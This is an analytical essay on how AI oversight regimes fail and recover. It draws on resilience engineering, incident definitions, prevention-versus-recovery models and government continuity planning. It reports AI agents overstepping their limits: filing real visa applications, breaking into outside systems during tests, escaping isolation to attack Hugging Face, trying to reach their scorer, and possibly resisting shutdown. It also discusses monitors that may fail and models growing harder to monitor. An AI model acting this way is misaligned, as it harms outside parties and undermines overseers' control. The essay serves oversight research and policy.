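# Designing AI Oversight to Recover After It Fails

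## What it means for AI oversight to fail and to recover

AI oversight means watching what an AI system does and correcting or stopping it when it goes wrong. Radiologists do this when they check the findings of a program that reads scans, and government testers do it when they try out a new model before its release. The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for high-risk systems. Most AI governance aims to prevent failures through testing, licensing or slower development. But oversight itself can fail. Overseers may miss what a system is doing, see it but have no power to act, or lose their budget. Designing for recovery means deciding in advance how they would regain their knowledge of what the system does and their ability to act on it. People disagree about how much effort this deserves compared with prevention.

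### What an oversight regime consists of

An oversight regime is everything that lets a society or an organisation watch an AI system and correct or stop it. It has four elements: evidence of what the system does, people who can judge that evidence, authority to decide, and the technical means to carry out the decision.

The list condenses a good deal of research on what human overseers need. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which assigned people monitor a system and intervene when their judgment, a set criterion or the law calls for it. Monitoring works only if the relevant signs are available and the overseer notices them and reads them correctly. To intervene, the overseer needs permission, skill, willingness and an action that is feasible at that moment.

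In one of their worked examples, radiologists check the output of a program that looks for bleeding in CT scans of the head. Suppose the program misses a bleed. A radiologist who sees only the program's verdict, and not the scan, has no evidence to check it against. An overseer who has the scan but never learned to read one cannot judge the evidence. A competent radiologist lacks authority if only a committee may overrule the program. If the program has already sent its report to the ward and nobody can recall it, the overseer lacks the technical means to correct it. In each case only one of the four elements is missing, but the patient is still sent home with a bleed.

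Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue more generally in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that an overseer is effective if and only if they have causal power over the system or its effects, epistemic access (enough knowledge of the situation and of what would help), self-control, and fitting intentions. All four conditions are necessary, so strength in one cannot make up for the absence of another. Causal power, as they define it, includes both authority and technical means. They warn of "pseudo-options", choices that only seem to influence the system, and give as examples a stop button that malfunctions and a workplace that by default ignores what the overseer does. The button is a failure of means that an engineer can repair, while the workplace is a failure of authority that only a board or a legislature can repair.

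The claim that losing any one element disables oversight needs qualification. Sterz and colleagues require only enough knowledge, not perfect knowledge, so an element can weaken for a long time before oversight stops working, and it may be hard to tell when that happens. They also write about a single overseer, while Gaube and colleagues describe layers of oversight: some people correct outputs as they appear, others redesign or retrain the system over a longer period, and compliance officers enforce law and contracts. A radiologist who lacks the power to suspend the program can pass the case to someone who has it. So no single person needs all four elements, as long as someone in the regime holds each one and these people can communicate reliably.

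### Incidents and oversight failures

An oversight failure is the loss of one or more of these elements, whether or not harm has followed. Officials, by contrast, have usually defined an AI incident by an attack or by harm. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), slides for a May workshop of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), proposed two categories: attacks on an AI system's security, and incidents in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction caused harm.

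Neither category fits an agent that breaks out of its assigned limits but harms nobody. In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named such events control incidents in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, voluntary guidance for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, which the US government now calls "super intelligence" agents. The agencies define a control incident as an occurrence in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the policies, controls or security measures an operator has set to bound the task or ensure human oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action, so the definition excludes an agent that obeys malicious text planted on a web page. The event counts even if it affects nobody outside the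 organisation. A near-miss is an occurrence that did not become a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one. The agencies distinguish control incidents, in which the AI system is the source, from cybersecurity incidents, in which a system or its information is the target.

Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, applies the definition to a case that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed the same month. A model under test was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August. The department processed none of them, and no hacking was involved. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations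 and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of such cases as minimal. Although the episode would barely count as an incident if harm were the test, it looks like a control incident under the October definition, as Hoefer argues.

Control incidents and oversight failures overlap, but either can occur alone. If an agent exceeds its task, a monitor catches it within seconds and the operator shuts it down, a control incident has occurred even though oversight worked. Oversight can also fail without a control incident, for example when an inspectorate receives no activity logs for a month in which the system behaves perfectly.

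Human mistakes often make an agent's mistakes possible. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during hacking exercises. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet. The people running the exercises had lost track of what their test could reach before any model did anything wrong. Government overseers have had similar trouble. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests the most advanced models, gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people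 and organisations.

### Five ways oversight fails

AI oversight can fail because the overseer is blind, too slow, powerless, dependent on the system it judges, or closed. These failures need very different repairs.

A blind overseer lacks usable evidence. Anthropic first searched roughly 141,000 transcripts for break-ins like those above but missed a set involving internet access. That set included an incident from January 2026 that came to light more than six months later. Blindness may become more common. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties behind monitorability are weakening in the models the institute tests before release. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it works as intended.

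Some overseers get the evidence but act on it too late. A Claude model sent a false tip about a homicide to the Philadelphia police in July 2026, and Hoefer records that Anthropic detected it in late September and notified the department in early October. A false tip does limited damage during a two-month delay, but an agent that makes unauthorised payments, one of the agencies' examples of a control incident, would do more.

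A powerless overseer sees the problem in time but cannot make anyone act on it. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) compared six arrangements for governing AI and found that AISI could not compel a developer to disclose information, change a model or hold back a release that the institute considered unsafe. Rost acknowledges that the ratings in the comparison are one analyst's judgment, but AISI's lack of these legal powers is a matter of record.

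Dependence is harder to spot, because a dependent overseer can look very well informed. After the missed incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first pass had flagged, so a Claude model was judging the conduct of Claude models. Human review was hardly an alternative, since one person spending a minute on each transcript would need about 77 working years. AISI describes it as typical for one frontier agent to monitor another. The danger is that a flaw shared by both models would make the monitor fail in the cases it exists to catch, while its reports still looked normal.

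Finally, an overseer can close for lack of staff, funds or a quorum (the minimum number of members who must take part in a decision). OpenAI dissolved its superalignment team, an internal safety group, in mid-2024, and Rost found that no outside mechanism made up for the loss. AISI is similarly vulnerable because a ministerial decision created it and no statute protects it. Its testing software, Inspect, is public and would remain available if AISI closed. Rost considers this only partial protection, because tools are of limited use when nobody has the authority to act on the results.

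The five kinds of failure can overlap or lead to one another. An overseer that loses its staff soon can't see what it is supposed to oversee, and one that has never tried to block a release may not know that it is powerless to do so. Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but unable to prevent it. Oversight of this kind has already failed, though the people carrying it out may not realize it.

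### What resilience engineering contributes

Resilience engineering studies how organisations keep working when something happens that their plans did not cover. Its cases come from settings such as space mission control, emergency rooms and the operation of large websites, so applying it to AI overseers is an analogy. The analogy is fairly close, because an overseer is also an organisation with limited staff that regularly faces surprises.

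*Four concepts for resilience* (Woods, 2015) separates four senses in which people use the word resilience. An imaginary inspectorate that reads a developer's activity logs every hour can illustrate them. Rebound means that when the log feed breaks, the inspectorate restores it and carries on as before. Robustness means that the break does no damage, because the inspectorate paid for a second feed. Graceful extensibility is the ability to stretch when a surprise pushes an organisation past the limits of its design. For example, the logs might keep arriving, but a new model no longer writes out its reasoning in them. The inspectorate then has to find other evidence, and people who can read it, fast enough to go on judging the system. Sustained adaptability is the capacity to keep making such changes over years, as models, laws and budgets shift. Woods locates this capacity in the way a whole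 network of organisations fits together.

Graceful extensibility is the sense of resilience that matters most for a failure nobody planned for. *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (Woods, 2016) describes its opposite, brittleness, as a rapid collapse of performance once events push a system beyond its boundaries. An overseer needs to watch for saturation, the point at which current demands use up all its capacity to respond. An inspectorate with every analyst working on one incident may look efficient, but it has nobody left for the next one. *Resilience is a Verb* (Woods, 2018) adds that the capacity to adapt must exist before a disruption requires it. Woods also cites a finding by Carlson and Doyle that highly optimised systems are robust to the disturbances they were designed for but fragile to others. An overseer that keeps tuning itself to past incidents could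 become worse at handling new kinds.

Woods holds that adaptation needs initiative from people close to the event, and that pressure to follow the plan and the rules destroys that initiative. This is hard to apply to a regulator, whose authority comes from rules. If an inspector improvises an order to shut down a system, a court may void it. Lawmakers would therefore have to give public overseers the authority to improvise before they need it.

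Erik Hollnagel, who helped found the field with Woods, defines a resilient system in *The four cornerstones of resilience engineering* as one that can adjust how it functions before, during or after a disturbance and so keep performing as required. In *Functional safety nets from a resilience engineering perspective* (2015), written for HindSight's aviation readers, he names four abilities behind this: to respond, to monitor, to learn and to anticipate. The imaginary inspectorate can respond if it has a team ready to order a halt and see it through. It monitors the AI system and also its own condition, for instance by checking whether the logs still arrive complete. It learns if it changes its procedures after an incident or a near-miss. It anticipates if someone on the staff is asking which coming change in the models will make today's evidence worthless.

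The four abilities depend on one another. Hollnagel considers the link from learning to responding the most important, because without learning the response always stays the same. A fixed response is adequate only where conditions hardly change, but what AI overseers watch changes with every new model.

### Recovery as regained and verified control

Recovery means regaining a verified ability to know what a system does, decide what to do about it and act on that decision. The ability must be verified because oversight can look restored when it is not. Even with the dashboards running and the staff back at work, the stop button may still be one of the pseudo-options that Sterz and colleagues describe, so someone has to press it to find out whether it works.

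Anthropic's widened search is an example of such a check and of its limits. The search found the four known incidents again, and Anthropic reported no others of similar or worse severity. Finding known cases is evidence that a search works on cases of that type. But there were only four, and by Anthropic's account Claude never tried to conceal what it had done, so the result is much weaker evidence about how well the search would work on a system that did.

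The definition does not require the old arrangement to return. Woods lists getting stuck in outdated approaches as one way organisations become brittle: people explain away evidence that their usual methods no longer work, and the methods become harder to change. Restoring an oversight regime exactly as it was can have the same effect. Internet access had been standard in AISI's cyber tests, and after its own incident the institute paused the riskiest of them. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes three changes the institute made before resuming: tighter controls on internet access, real-time monitoring of tests, and a reassessment of how it designs tests and their environments. Restoring the old set-up would have been quicker, but it would have recreated the conditions of the incident.

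There is still a case for restoring the old oversight regime. If the failure had an outside cause, such as a power cut or a lapsed budget, the old design may not have been at fault, and people already know how to use it. A legislature may also have chosen it, while an emergency substitute that stays in place has no such mandate. After a failure, investigators need to determine whether the old regime contributed to it, but this can take longer than a powerful system should run without oversight.

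Because of that gap in time, recovery follows a set order. First, someone notices that an element of oversight is missing. They then halt the AI system, or narrow what it can do, without causing further harm or damaging the records. Stopping comes this early because, according to Hollnagel, people must damp or delay events before they can re-establish control. Hollnagel adds that a safety net is useless if people have to start preparing it when the fall begins. Next, a person or body named in advance stands in for an overseer who cannot act, much as governments name successors in their plans for surviving a disaster. While the stand-in serves, staff rebuild the missing element or replace it with a better one. Finally, the system restarts in stages, on conditions that someone certifies.

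In practice, these steps will overlap, and an overseer that has only lost visibility may not need a substitute. The guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA follows a similar sequence of preparing, detecting, responding, recovering and reporting, and it includes a check on containment before agents resume work. It is written for operators who can still act, and none of its ten headings covers a substitute for one who cannot.

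## When to invest in recovery and when only prevention helps

Preparing to recover takes money and staff that an overseer could otherwise use for prevention. An inspectorate with ten skilled analysts can have all ten test new models before release, or it can keep three of them free to take over when its monitoring breaks. The better choice depends mostly on whether people can still undo the damage once oversight is restored. If they can undo most of it, halving the time to recovery helps about as much as halving the number of failures. If the damage soon becomes permanent, a recovery plan that takes weeks helps very little.

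### The case for resilience

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky described this choice as one between anticipation and resilience. Anticipation means predicting dangers and preventing them before they do damage. Resilience is the capacity to cope with unexpected dangers once they have appeared, and to learn from them. Wildavsky favoured anticipation where people can predict a danger and know an effective remedy. Without that knowledge, he thought, people spend their resources on dangers that never arrive and have too little left to cope with the dangers that do.

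The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will sooner or later have a serious accident, however much people try to anticipate failures. These systems are complex, meaning that their parts affect one another in ways operators cannot foresee, and tightly coupled, meaning that each effect follows too fast for anyone to step in. Extra safety devices can make things worse because they add more parts that interact. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) applies this idea to AI agents and concludes that lawmakers should treat the agents' failures as normal, however fast or slowly companies develop them. But Perrow advised abandoning nuclear power and nuclear weapons, and his argument favours not building any system in which an accident is both inevitable and catastrophic.

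The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for resilience in AI policy in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They think precaution suits AI badly because AI's risks are hard to establish before people use it. They use "resilience" to mean steps taken before harm occurs that limit the damage when it does. They mainly oppose nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit how many actors have powerful AI, such as export controls, licences and bans on models that anyone can download. They argue that the knowledge needed to build such models is already widespread and the cost keeps falling, so governments would have to make the controls ever more intrusive. A society that relied on these controls would also be badly exposed if someone leaked a model.

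In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the most advanced ones. If restrictions can gain only that much time, they argue, the urgent task is to use it to prepare. Their precedent is the early internet, when self-spreading programs called worms did billions of dollars of damage. Companies learned to patch software faster, test it automatically and pay outsiders to report flaws, and nobody restricted access to computers. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the change was painful and that earlier government action might have reduced the harm.

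Narayanan and Kapoor's case for resilience covers more than the recovery of oversight. A hospital that patches its software, for example, is more resilient even if nobody knows what any AI system is doing. Still, a recovering overseer would need several of the measures they list, including technical expertise in government, early warning systems and a duty to report adverse events. They expect these to help whatever AI turns out to be. They also favour more open models and several competing regulators, but admit that this could make a superintelligent system (one far more capable than people) harder to control. Planning for recovery belongs mostly to the less controversial part of their programme. Their case is also narrower in one respect, because it argues against nonproliferation, and an overseer can test models before release or improve a developer's security without limiting who may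 build AI.

Governments have done little to build resilience so far. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls current efforts at AI resilience "uneven and largely untested", and Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, consider resilience the most neglected defence. Kapoor and Narayanan suspect that the neglect is political, because a president acting alone can restrict a handful of companies, whereas resilience needs legislation, funding and cooperation among agencies, firms and hospitals. If they are right, some cheap and useful steps are probably still available. After the faulty CrowdStrike software update of July 2024 grounded flights and disrupted hospitals, technicians had to repair many computers by hand. A government that had named an emergency contact for AI and rehearsed with the main cloud companies would lose less time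 in a similar event. But nobody knows how much harm such measures would avert, because they are largely untested.

### The case for putting prevention first

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that nobody could recover from the most serious failure, in which a superintelligent AI overpowers humanity. Engineers normally learn from things that break, but they would have only one chance with such a system. In the book's argument, researchers can practise on systems too weak to overpower humanity, but their methods must then work the first time on one that is strong enough, because nobody would be left to correct a failure. According to *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book calls for an immediate global halt, with computing power consolidated and monitored under a treaty.

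The argument assumes that lessons from weaker systems will not carry over well enough and that the first failure of a strong system will be total. If both are true, a recovery plan is useless once systems are that strong, although it may still help with today's models. *The Checklist*, an essay on what success in AI safety would involve, makes a similar distinction. It allows for mistakes before AI reaches the highest level of capability, but predicts that at that level so much will happen so fast that recovery from major errors is unlikely.

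Harm can also be permanent on a much smaller scale. A developer cannot recall a stolen model once copies have spread, and a fabricated accusation can keep ruining someone's career after a court orders a retraction. To judge whether repair will work, an overseer can check whether anyone could restore what existed before, whether the harm spreads faster than a correction, and whether it has changed whom people trust. When all three answers are unfavorable, investigators and courts can repair little of the harm, so the effort has to go into prevention.

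The most prominent preventive proposals of 2026 would slow AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI increasingly builds the next generation of AI, which could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. The second is an incident in July in which OpenAI agents under test attacked outside organisations. He fears that within six to twelve months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because researchers could not have learned much about such dangers from the weaker models of the time, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well.

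In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls a complete stop "infeasible and undesirable" and believes the right choices can make the risks very small. The November essay proposes that a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day version. It has also delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei calls this "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. OpenAI had already paused its most advanced training in August, after an unreleased model escaped its test environment (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). Both companies have acknowledged that slowing down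 hurts them competitively (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*).

These measures may delay dangerous capabilities much less than they seem to. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports estimates from a model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research would continue, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. If companies observed a 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress, the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone it by about two months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to estimate the effect on superintelligence,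 and found that a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The delays are this short because researchers would keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both are far shorter than the year or two that Amodei hopes for.

All these figures are highly uncertain, and they measure only when capabilities arrive, which is just part of what Anthropic wanted from the delay. It planned to use the six weeks mainly to protect its model weights (the files that make up a trained model) and to improve alignment (how reliably the model does what people intend). Better protection could prevent a theft even if dangerous capabilities arrived only two days later.

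The AI Futures Project wants a far longer delay. Its plan, which Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July, would put off superintelligence until 2040. Lifland argues that making the risks very small would require many years of slowdown and therefore, most likely, an agreement with China. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also doubts that careful work at companies like Anthropic will be enough, though he agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems.

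Recovery planning would still be necessary if AI development slowed. Perez observes that the pacing proposals address how fast capabilities grow but don't settle who may stop a system already running. Two extra months is very little time to solve alignment, but it is enough to appoint a deputy for an overseer or check that a backup monitor works.

### Risk as a product of stages

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), offer a way to compare the two approaches. A catastrophe that kills everyone has to start, grow to a global scale and then reach the last survivors. The chance of extinction is therefore a product:

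P(extinction) = P(start) × P(global scale, if it starts) × P(reaches everyone, if global)

Prevention lowers the first probability, response the second and resilience the third. Suppose they are 10%, 50% and 2%, which multiply to 0.1%. Halving any one of them lowers the product to 0.05%, and *Defense in depth*, a reference entry on the subject, explains that this is true whatever the probability's starting size. But a cut of one percentage point has a larger effect on the product when the probability is smaller. Taking one point off the first probability lowers the product only to 0.09%, while taking one point off the third halves it.

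Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that it is usually best to invest significantly in all three layers. That makes sense if each layer becomes harder to improve as people work on it, because the probability that is easiest to halve is then likely to belong to a layer they have neglected. By analogy, an AI disaster may require that oversight fails, that the failure lasts long enough to do serious harm, and that the harm becomes permanent. For a superintelligent system, Yudkowsky and Soares in effect put the probabilities of the last two steps close to 100% and believe that nobody can lower them, so they could accept the formula and still reject the advice to spread investment.

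The formula can also mislead someone who assumes the layers fail independently. If a developer runs its main monitor and its backup on the same cloud account, one outage disables both, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Once the main monitor has failed, the backup is then far more likely to fail than its ordinary failure rate suggests. The formula also counts only extinction. Most oversight failures do lesser harm, which prevention avoids but a last line of defence does not, so anyone who also cares about that harm has a reason to invest somewhat more in the early layers.

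### A worked comparison

A simple model of expected loss can take in both ordinary and permanent harm. Suppose that oversight fails λ times a year on average and that each failure lasts T days until recovery. Each day does h units of repairable harm and carries a constant risk, μ, that the loss becomes irreversible, which costs a further H units. The expected loss per year is

λ[hT + (1 − e^(−μT))H]

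The term hT is the repairable harm from one failure. The expression e^(−μT) is the chance of getting through T days without an irreversible loss, so 1 − e^(−μT) is the chance of suffering one.

The following numbers are invented and only illustrate how the model behaves. Let λ be 0.2, or one failure every five years, with h = 1, T = 60 and H = 10,000. The false tip to the Philadelphia police took roughly 60 days to come to light. If μ is 0.001, a 60-day failure has about a 6% chance of becoming irreversible, and the yearly loss is 0.2 × (60 + 582), or about 128. If μ is 0.1, the chance is 99.8% and the yearly loss is about 2,007.

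| Change | Yearly loss, slow danger (μ = 0.001) | Yearly loss, fast danger (μ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 128 | 2,007 |
| Half as many failures | 64 | 1,004 |
| Recovery in 30 days | 65 | 1,906 |
| Recovery in 7 days | 15 | 1,008 |
| Recovery in 1 day | 2 | 191 |

When the danger is slow, halving the recovery time helps almost exactly as much as halving the number of failures. When it is fast, with μ at 0.1, the average time to an irreversible loss is ten days, and recovery starts to help noticeably only once it is about that quick. Recovering in 30 days is hardly better than recovering in 60, because the loss has almost certainly become permanent by day 30. Recovering in a week does as much good as halving the number of failures, and recovering in a day removes nine-tenths of the loss. An overseer should therefore estimate how long it has until a loss becomes irreversible before giving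 up on recovery or choosing a plan that is only somewhat faster than the old one.

In this model, halving the recovery time never does more good than halving the number of failures, because fewer failures mean less harm of both kinds. Whether to invest in recovery first therefore depends on what each improvement costs. Suppose halving the number of failures would mean doubling all testing before release, while halving the recovery time would take a second log feed and a trained deputy. If the danger is slow, the overseer should start with the feed and the deputy. It can also try to lower μ, for instance by making an agent wait before it does anything irreversible. Lowering μ from 0.1 to 0.001 would cut the loss by about 94%.

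Most overseers will face both kinds of danger. Suppose that nine failures in ten are slow and one is fast, with the other numbers unchanged. The yearly loss is about 316. Preventing half of the fast failures reduces the loss by 100, although they are only a tenth of all failures. Halving the recovery time for all failures reduces it by 67, and preventing half of the slow failures reduces it by 58. With these numbers, prevention does the most good when it focuses on the few failures that would soon become permanent, and faster recovery is a good way to deal with the rest.

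### What the model leaves out

Nobody can measure these quantities well. Narayanan and Kapoor object to any policy based on estimated probabilities of AI catastrophe, because there is no record of similar events and no precise theory from which to calculate them. Forecasters' personal estimates often differ by a factor of ten or more. This objection rules out using the model to set a budget, but it applies less to a comparison like the one above, which needs only a rough judgment of whether a loss would become permanent within days or within years.

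The model also assumes that every day of failure is equally harmful, but an agent that keeps copying itself or taking over more computers would do more harm each day than the day before. If daily harm grew in proportion to the time elapsed, halving the recovery time would cut the repairable harm to a quarter, and fast recovery could be worth more than prevention.

T is harder to shorten than it looks, because it includes the time between the oversight failure and when someone notices it. Responding faster to alarms would not have helped with the January incident, which Anthropic overlooked for more than six months. T also varies between failures, so an overseer that recovers in a day on average may still take a month in the case that matters most.

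Stopping a system also has downsides, which the model leaves out. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its two most capable models. As Perez recounts, the company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone, including the cyber-defenders who had been using one of them. An overseer that halts the system completely at every doubtful signal may do more harm than the failures it is meant to prevent.

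Finally, H is a finite number, but if the irreversible loss is human extinction, many people would refuse to put a number on it, and there would be no later years in which to do better. This strengthens the case for prevention wherever extinction is a serious possibility.

### Failures that nobody can undo

The model includes irreversible losses, but it cannot show whether preparing for them is pointless. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) considers scenarios in which humans cannot regain control. It recommends limiting in advance what a hostile AI could use in them, for example by monitoring bioengineering equipment. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend very similar measures, such as better screening of synthetic DNA orders, and also call them resilience. Supporters of prevention could back both proposals without changing their position, because the measures act before the loss occurs.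 Much of the disagreement between the two camps about these scenarios is therefore over what to call the same policy.

Many failures are also recoverable at first. Perez describes the July incident that alarmed Amodei, which involved about 1,200 OpenAI agents in an internal test of their hacking abilities. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they found a way to communicate and reached the open internet, and about 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. OpenAI's oversight had failed, but an outside organisation contained the damage while OpenAI was still unaware of it.

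This shows that recovery was possible from an attack by mid-2026 agents. It is poor evidence that recovery would be possible from an attack by much stronger ones, which is why Amodei treats it as a warning. The warning is useful only if people change something before a stronger system fails in the same way.

### Systems that resist recovery

A recovery plan should not depend on the AI system's cooperation. Plans for machines usually assume that the machine is indifferent to being switched off, but Perez points out that a sufficiently capable AI system could act strategically against an interruption, by routing around it or resisting the people who try to contain it. The July agents evaded their isolation and tried to reach the automated scorer that graded them. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, add that OpenAI agents also attacked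 a software repository and tried to upload malicious code. None of this is evidence that the agents fought a shutdown, but agents that get around restrictions in pursuit of a score might get around a stop order for the same reason.

In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor were confident that people could manage this. They called deception by AI systems an engineering problem and argued that defenders have the advantage because they can inspect a system from the inside and add defences around whatever it might attack. They also expected a badly behaved system to fail tests in less critical settings long before anyone trusted it with important decisions. In 2026 a defence at the target worked, as they had predicted, but the attack began in the test that was supposed to reveal bad behaviour safely. AISI's finding that advanced models are becoming harder to monitor also casts doubt on their expectation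 that detection will keep up with deception.

In the loss model, resistance lengthens T and may also raise μ, so it turns slow dangers into fast ones. An overseer's best response is to keep some way of monitoring and stopping the system that the system cannot interfere with. Without one, the overseer's estimate of recovery time applies only to a system that cooperates with being stopped, and the overseer should put more of its effort into prevention.

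### Whether a safety net invites risk

Moral hazard is the tendency to take more risks when someone else will bear part of the loss. Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that American drivers had responded to compulsory safety equipment by driving less carefully, so the equipment had not reduced deaths overall. Later research has mostly found a smaller offsetting effect. An AI developer might likewise release a model sooner if it expected others to contain any failure, the way Hugging Face contained one for OpenAI.

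In the loss model, cutting the recovery time from 60 days to 30 lowers the loss caused by a slow danger from 128 to 65. Failures would have to become almost twice as frequent to cancel that gain. With a fast danger, the gain is so small that a 5% rise in failures would cancel it.

Regulators can weaken the incentive by making developers pay for the harm they cause. In passages Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei argues that AI companies should be liable when they fail to take reasonable care, and that complying with AI legislation should not protect them. Both think liability alone is not enough. A company cannot pay for a catastrophe that costs more than everything it owns, and it may go bankrupt long before then. A regulator could also require a tested recovery plan in addition to safety testing, so that having a plan doesn't entitle a developer to test less.

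Prevention can also make people complacent. Kapoor and Narayanan warn that if a country relies on keeping powerful AI in a few hands and neglects everything else, the damage will be greater when that barrier breaks. Similarly, a developer whose model has passed every test may see little reason to rehearse a shutdown. But when a failure could become permanent within days, overconfidence in recovery is more dangerous than overconfidence in prevention, so regulators should be least willing to accept a recovery plan in exchange for weaker testing in those cases.

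## Deciding which oversight functions must survive a failure

An overseer that loses half its staff and its main computer system overnight can't keep doing everything. Its annual report can wait for months, but it may have only hours to restore its power to stop a dangerous system. A recovery plan therefore has to name the overseer's essential functions, which are the tasks that must continue or resume within a stated time, whatever else goes wrong. Governments have planned for losses like this since the Cold War, and financial regulators now require banks to do so. Their methods apply fairly well to AI oversight.

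### Continuity of government

Continuity of government is planning to keep a state working after an attack or a disaster. In the United States it grew out of the fear that a nuclear strike would destroy Washington. Emergency agencies put reserve command centres underground at Mount Weather, according to the encyclopedia entry *Continuity of Government, United States*. ABC News' *Secret 'Armageddon Plan' in Motion on 9/11* describes a plan for three teams of about 50 officials, each including a Cabinet member ready to become president. If nuclear war seemed imminent, the teams would leave for different parts of the country, and each in turn could take over running it.

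That plan was mainly about who would be in charge, whereas the current rules start from the work that has to get done. The policy behind them is partly secret. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which runs the system, does not release the National Continuity Policy of 2016. A newer memorandum of the same name dates from 19 January 2025, the day before President Trump returned to office. Two months later, the White House's *Executive Order 14239* (2025) called for a review of all continuity policies within 180 days. The White House's *National Resilience Strategy* (2026), published in June, announces no replacement. The privacy group EPIC's *Presidential Directives on Cybersecurity and AI* (2025) explains that presidential directives stay in force under a new president unless a later one supersedes them. But presidents don't have to publish them, so a secret replacement could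 exist. The most detailed public rules appear to be two directives that FEMA issued in August 2024.

FEMA's *Federal Executive Branch Essential Functions Risk Identification and Management* (2024) requires each agency to list the main tasks that the law gives it. The agency then picks its mission essential functions from that list, which are the tasks that accomplish its core mission and cannot wait until an emergency is over. FEMA's mission essential functions include coordinating national recovery after a disaster. Some of these functions also support one of eight national essential functions, such as defending the country or stabilising the economy. If that support must never stop, an interagency board reviews the function and a national coordinator can approve it as a primary mission essential function. Agencies also list the supporting activities that keep essential functions from stopping,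 such as keeping the computers running.

A function can be essential even if the agency seldom performs it, because the need for it may arise at any time. For example, an overseer may go years without ordering an AI system to halt and still need to be able to do so without delay.

Every essential function has a maximum tolerable downtime, the longest interruption before the mission suffers unacceptably. An agency must also be able to resume all its essential functions within 12 hours of activating its continuity plan, and sustain them for at least 30 days or until normal operations resume. Downtime starts when the function stops, but the 12 hours start only when the agency activates the plan. An agency that takes three days to notice a failure could therefore meet the 12-hour rule and still exceed a one-day downtime limit by more than two days.

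For each function, an accountable official then specifies exactly which staff, equipment, information, sites and outside partners it needs. One of FEMA's example entries requires four licensed civil engineers with secret clearance at the alternate site within eight hours. A similar entry for an AI overseer might require two evaluators who can read a model's transcripts, with working passwords for the test computers, within six hours.

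FEMA's *Federal Executive Branch Continuity Program Management Requirements* (2024) divides continuity into four phases. In the first, readiness and preparedness, the agency writes its plans and trains its staff. In the second, activation, leaders can decide to put the plans into effect (an active trigger), or conditions agreed in advance can do so when no leader is available (a passive trigger). In the third, continuity operations, the agency performs its essential functions, often from another site or by transferring them to other people (devolution). In the fourth, it establishes a "new normal" at the old site or a different one.

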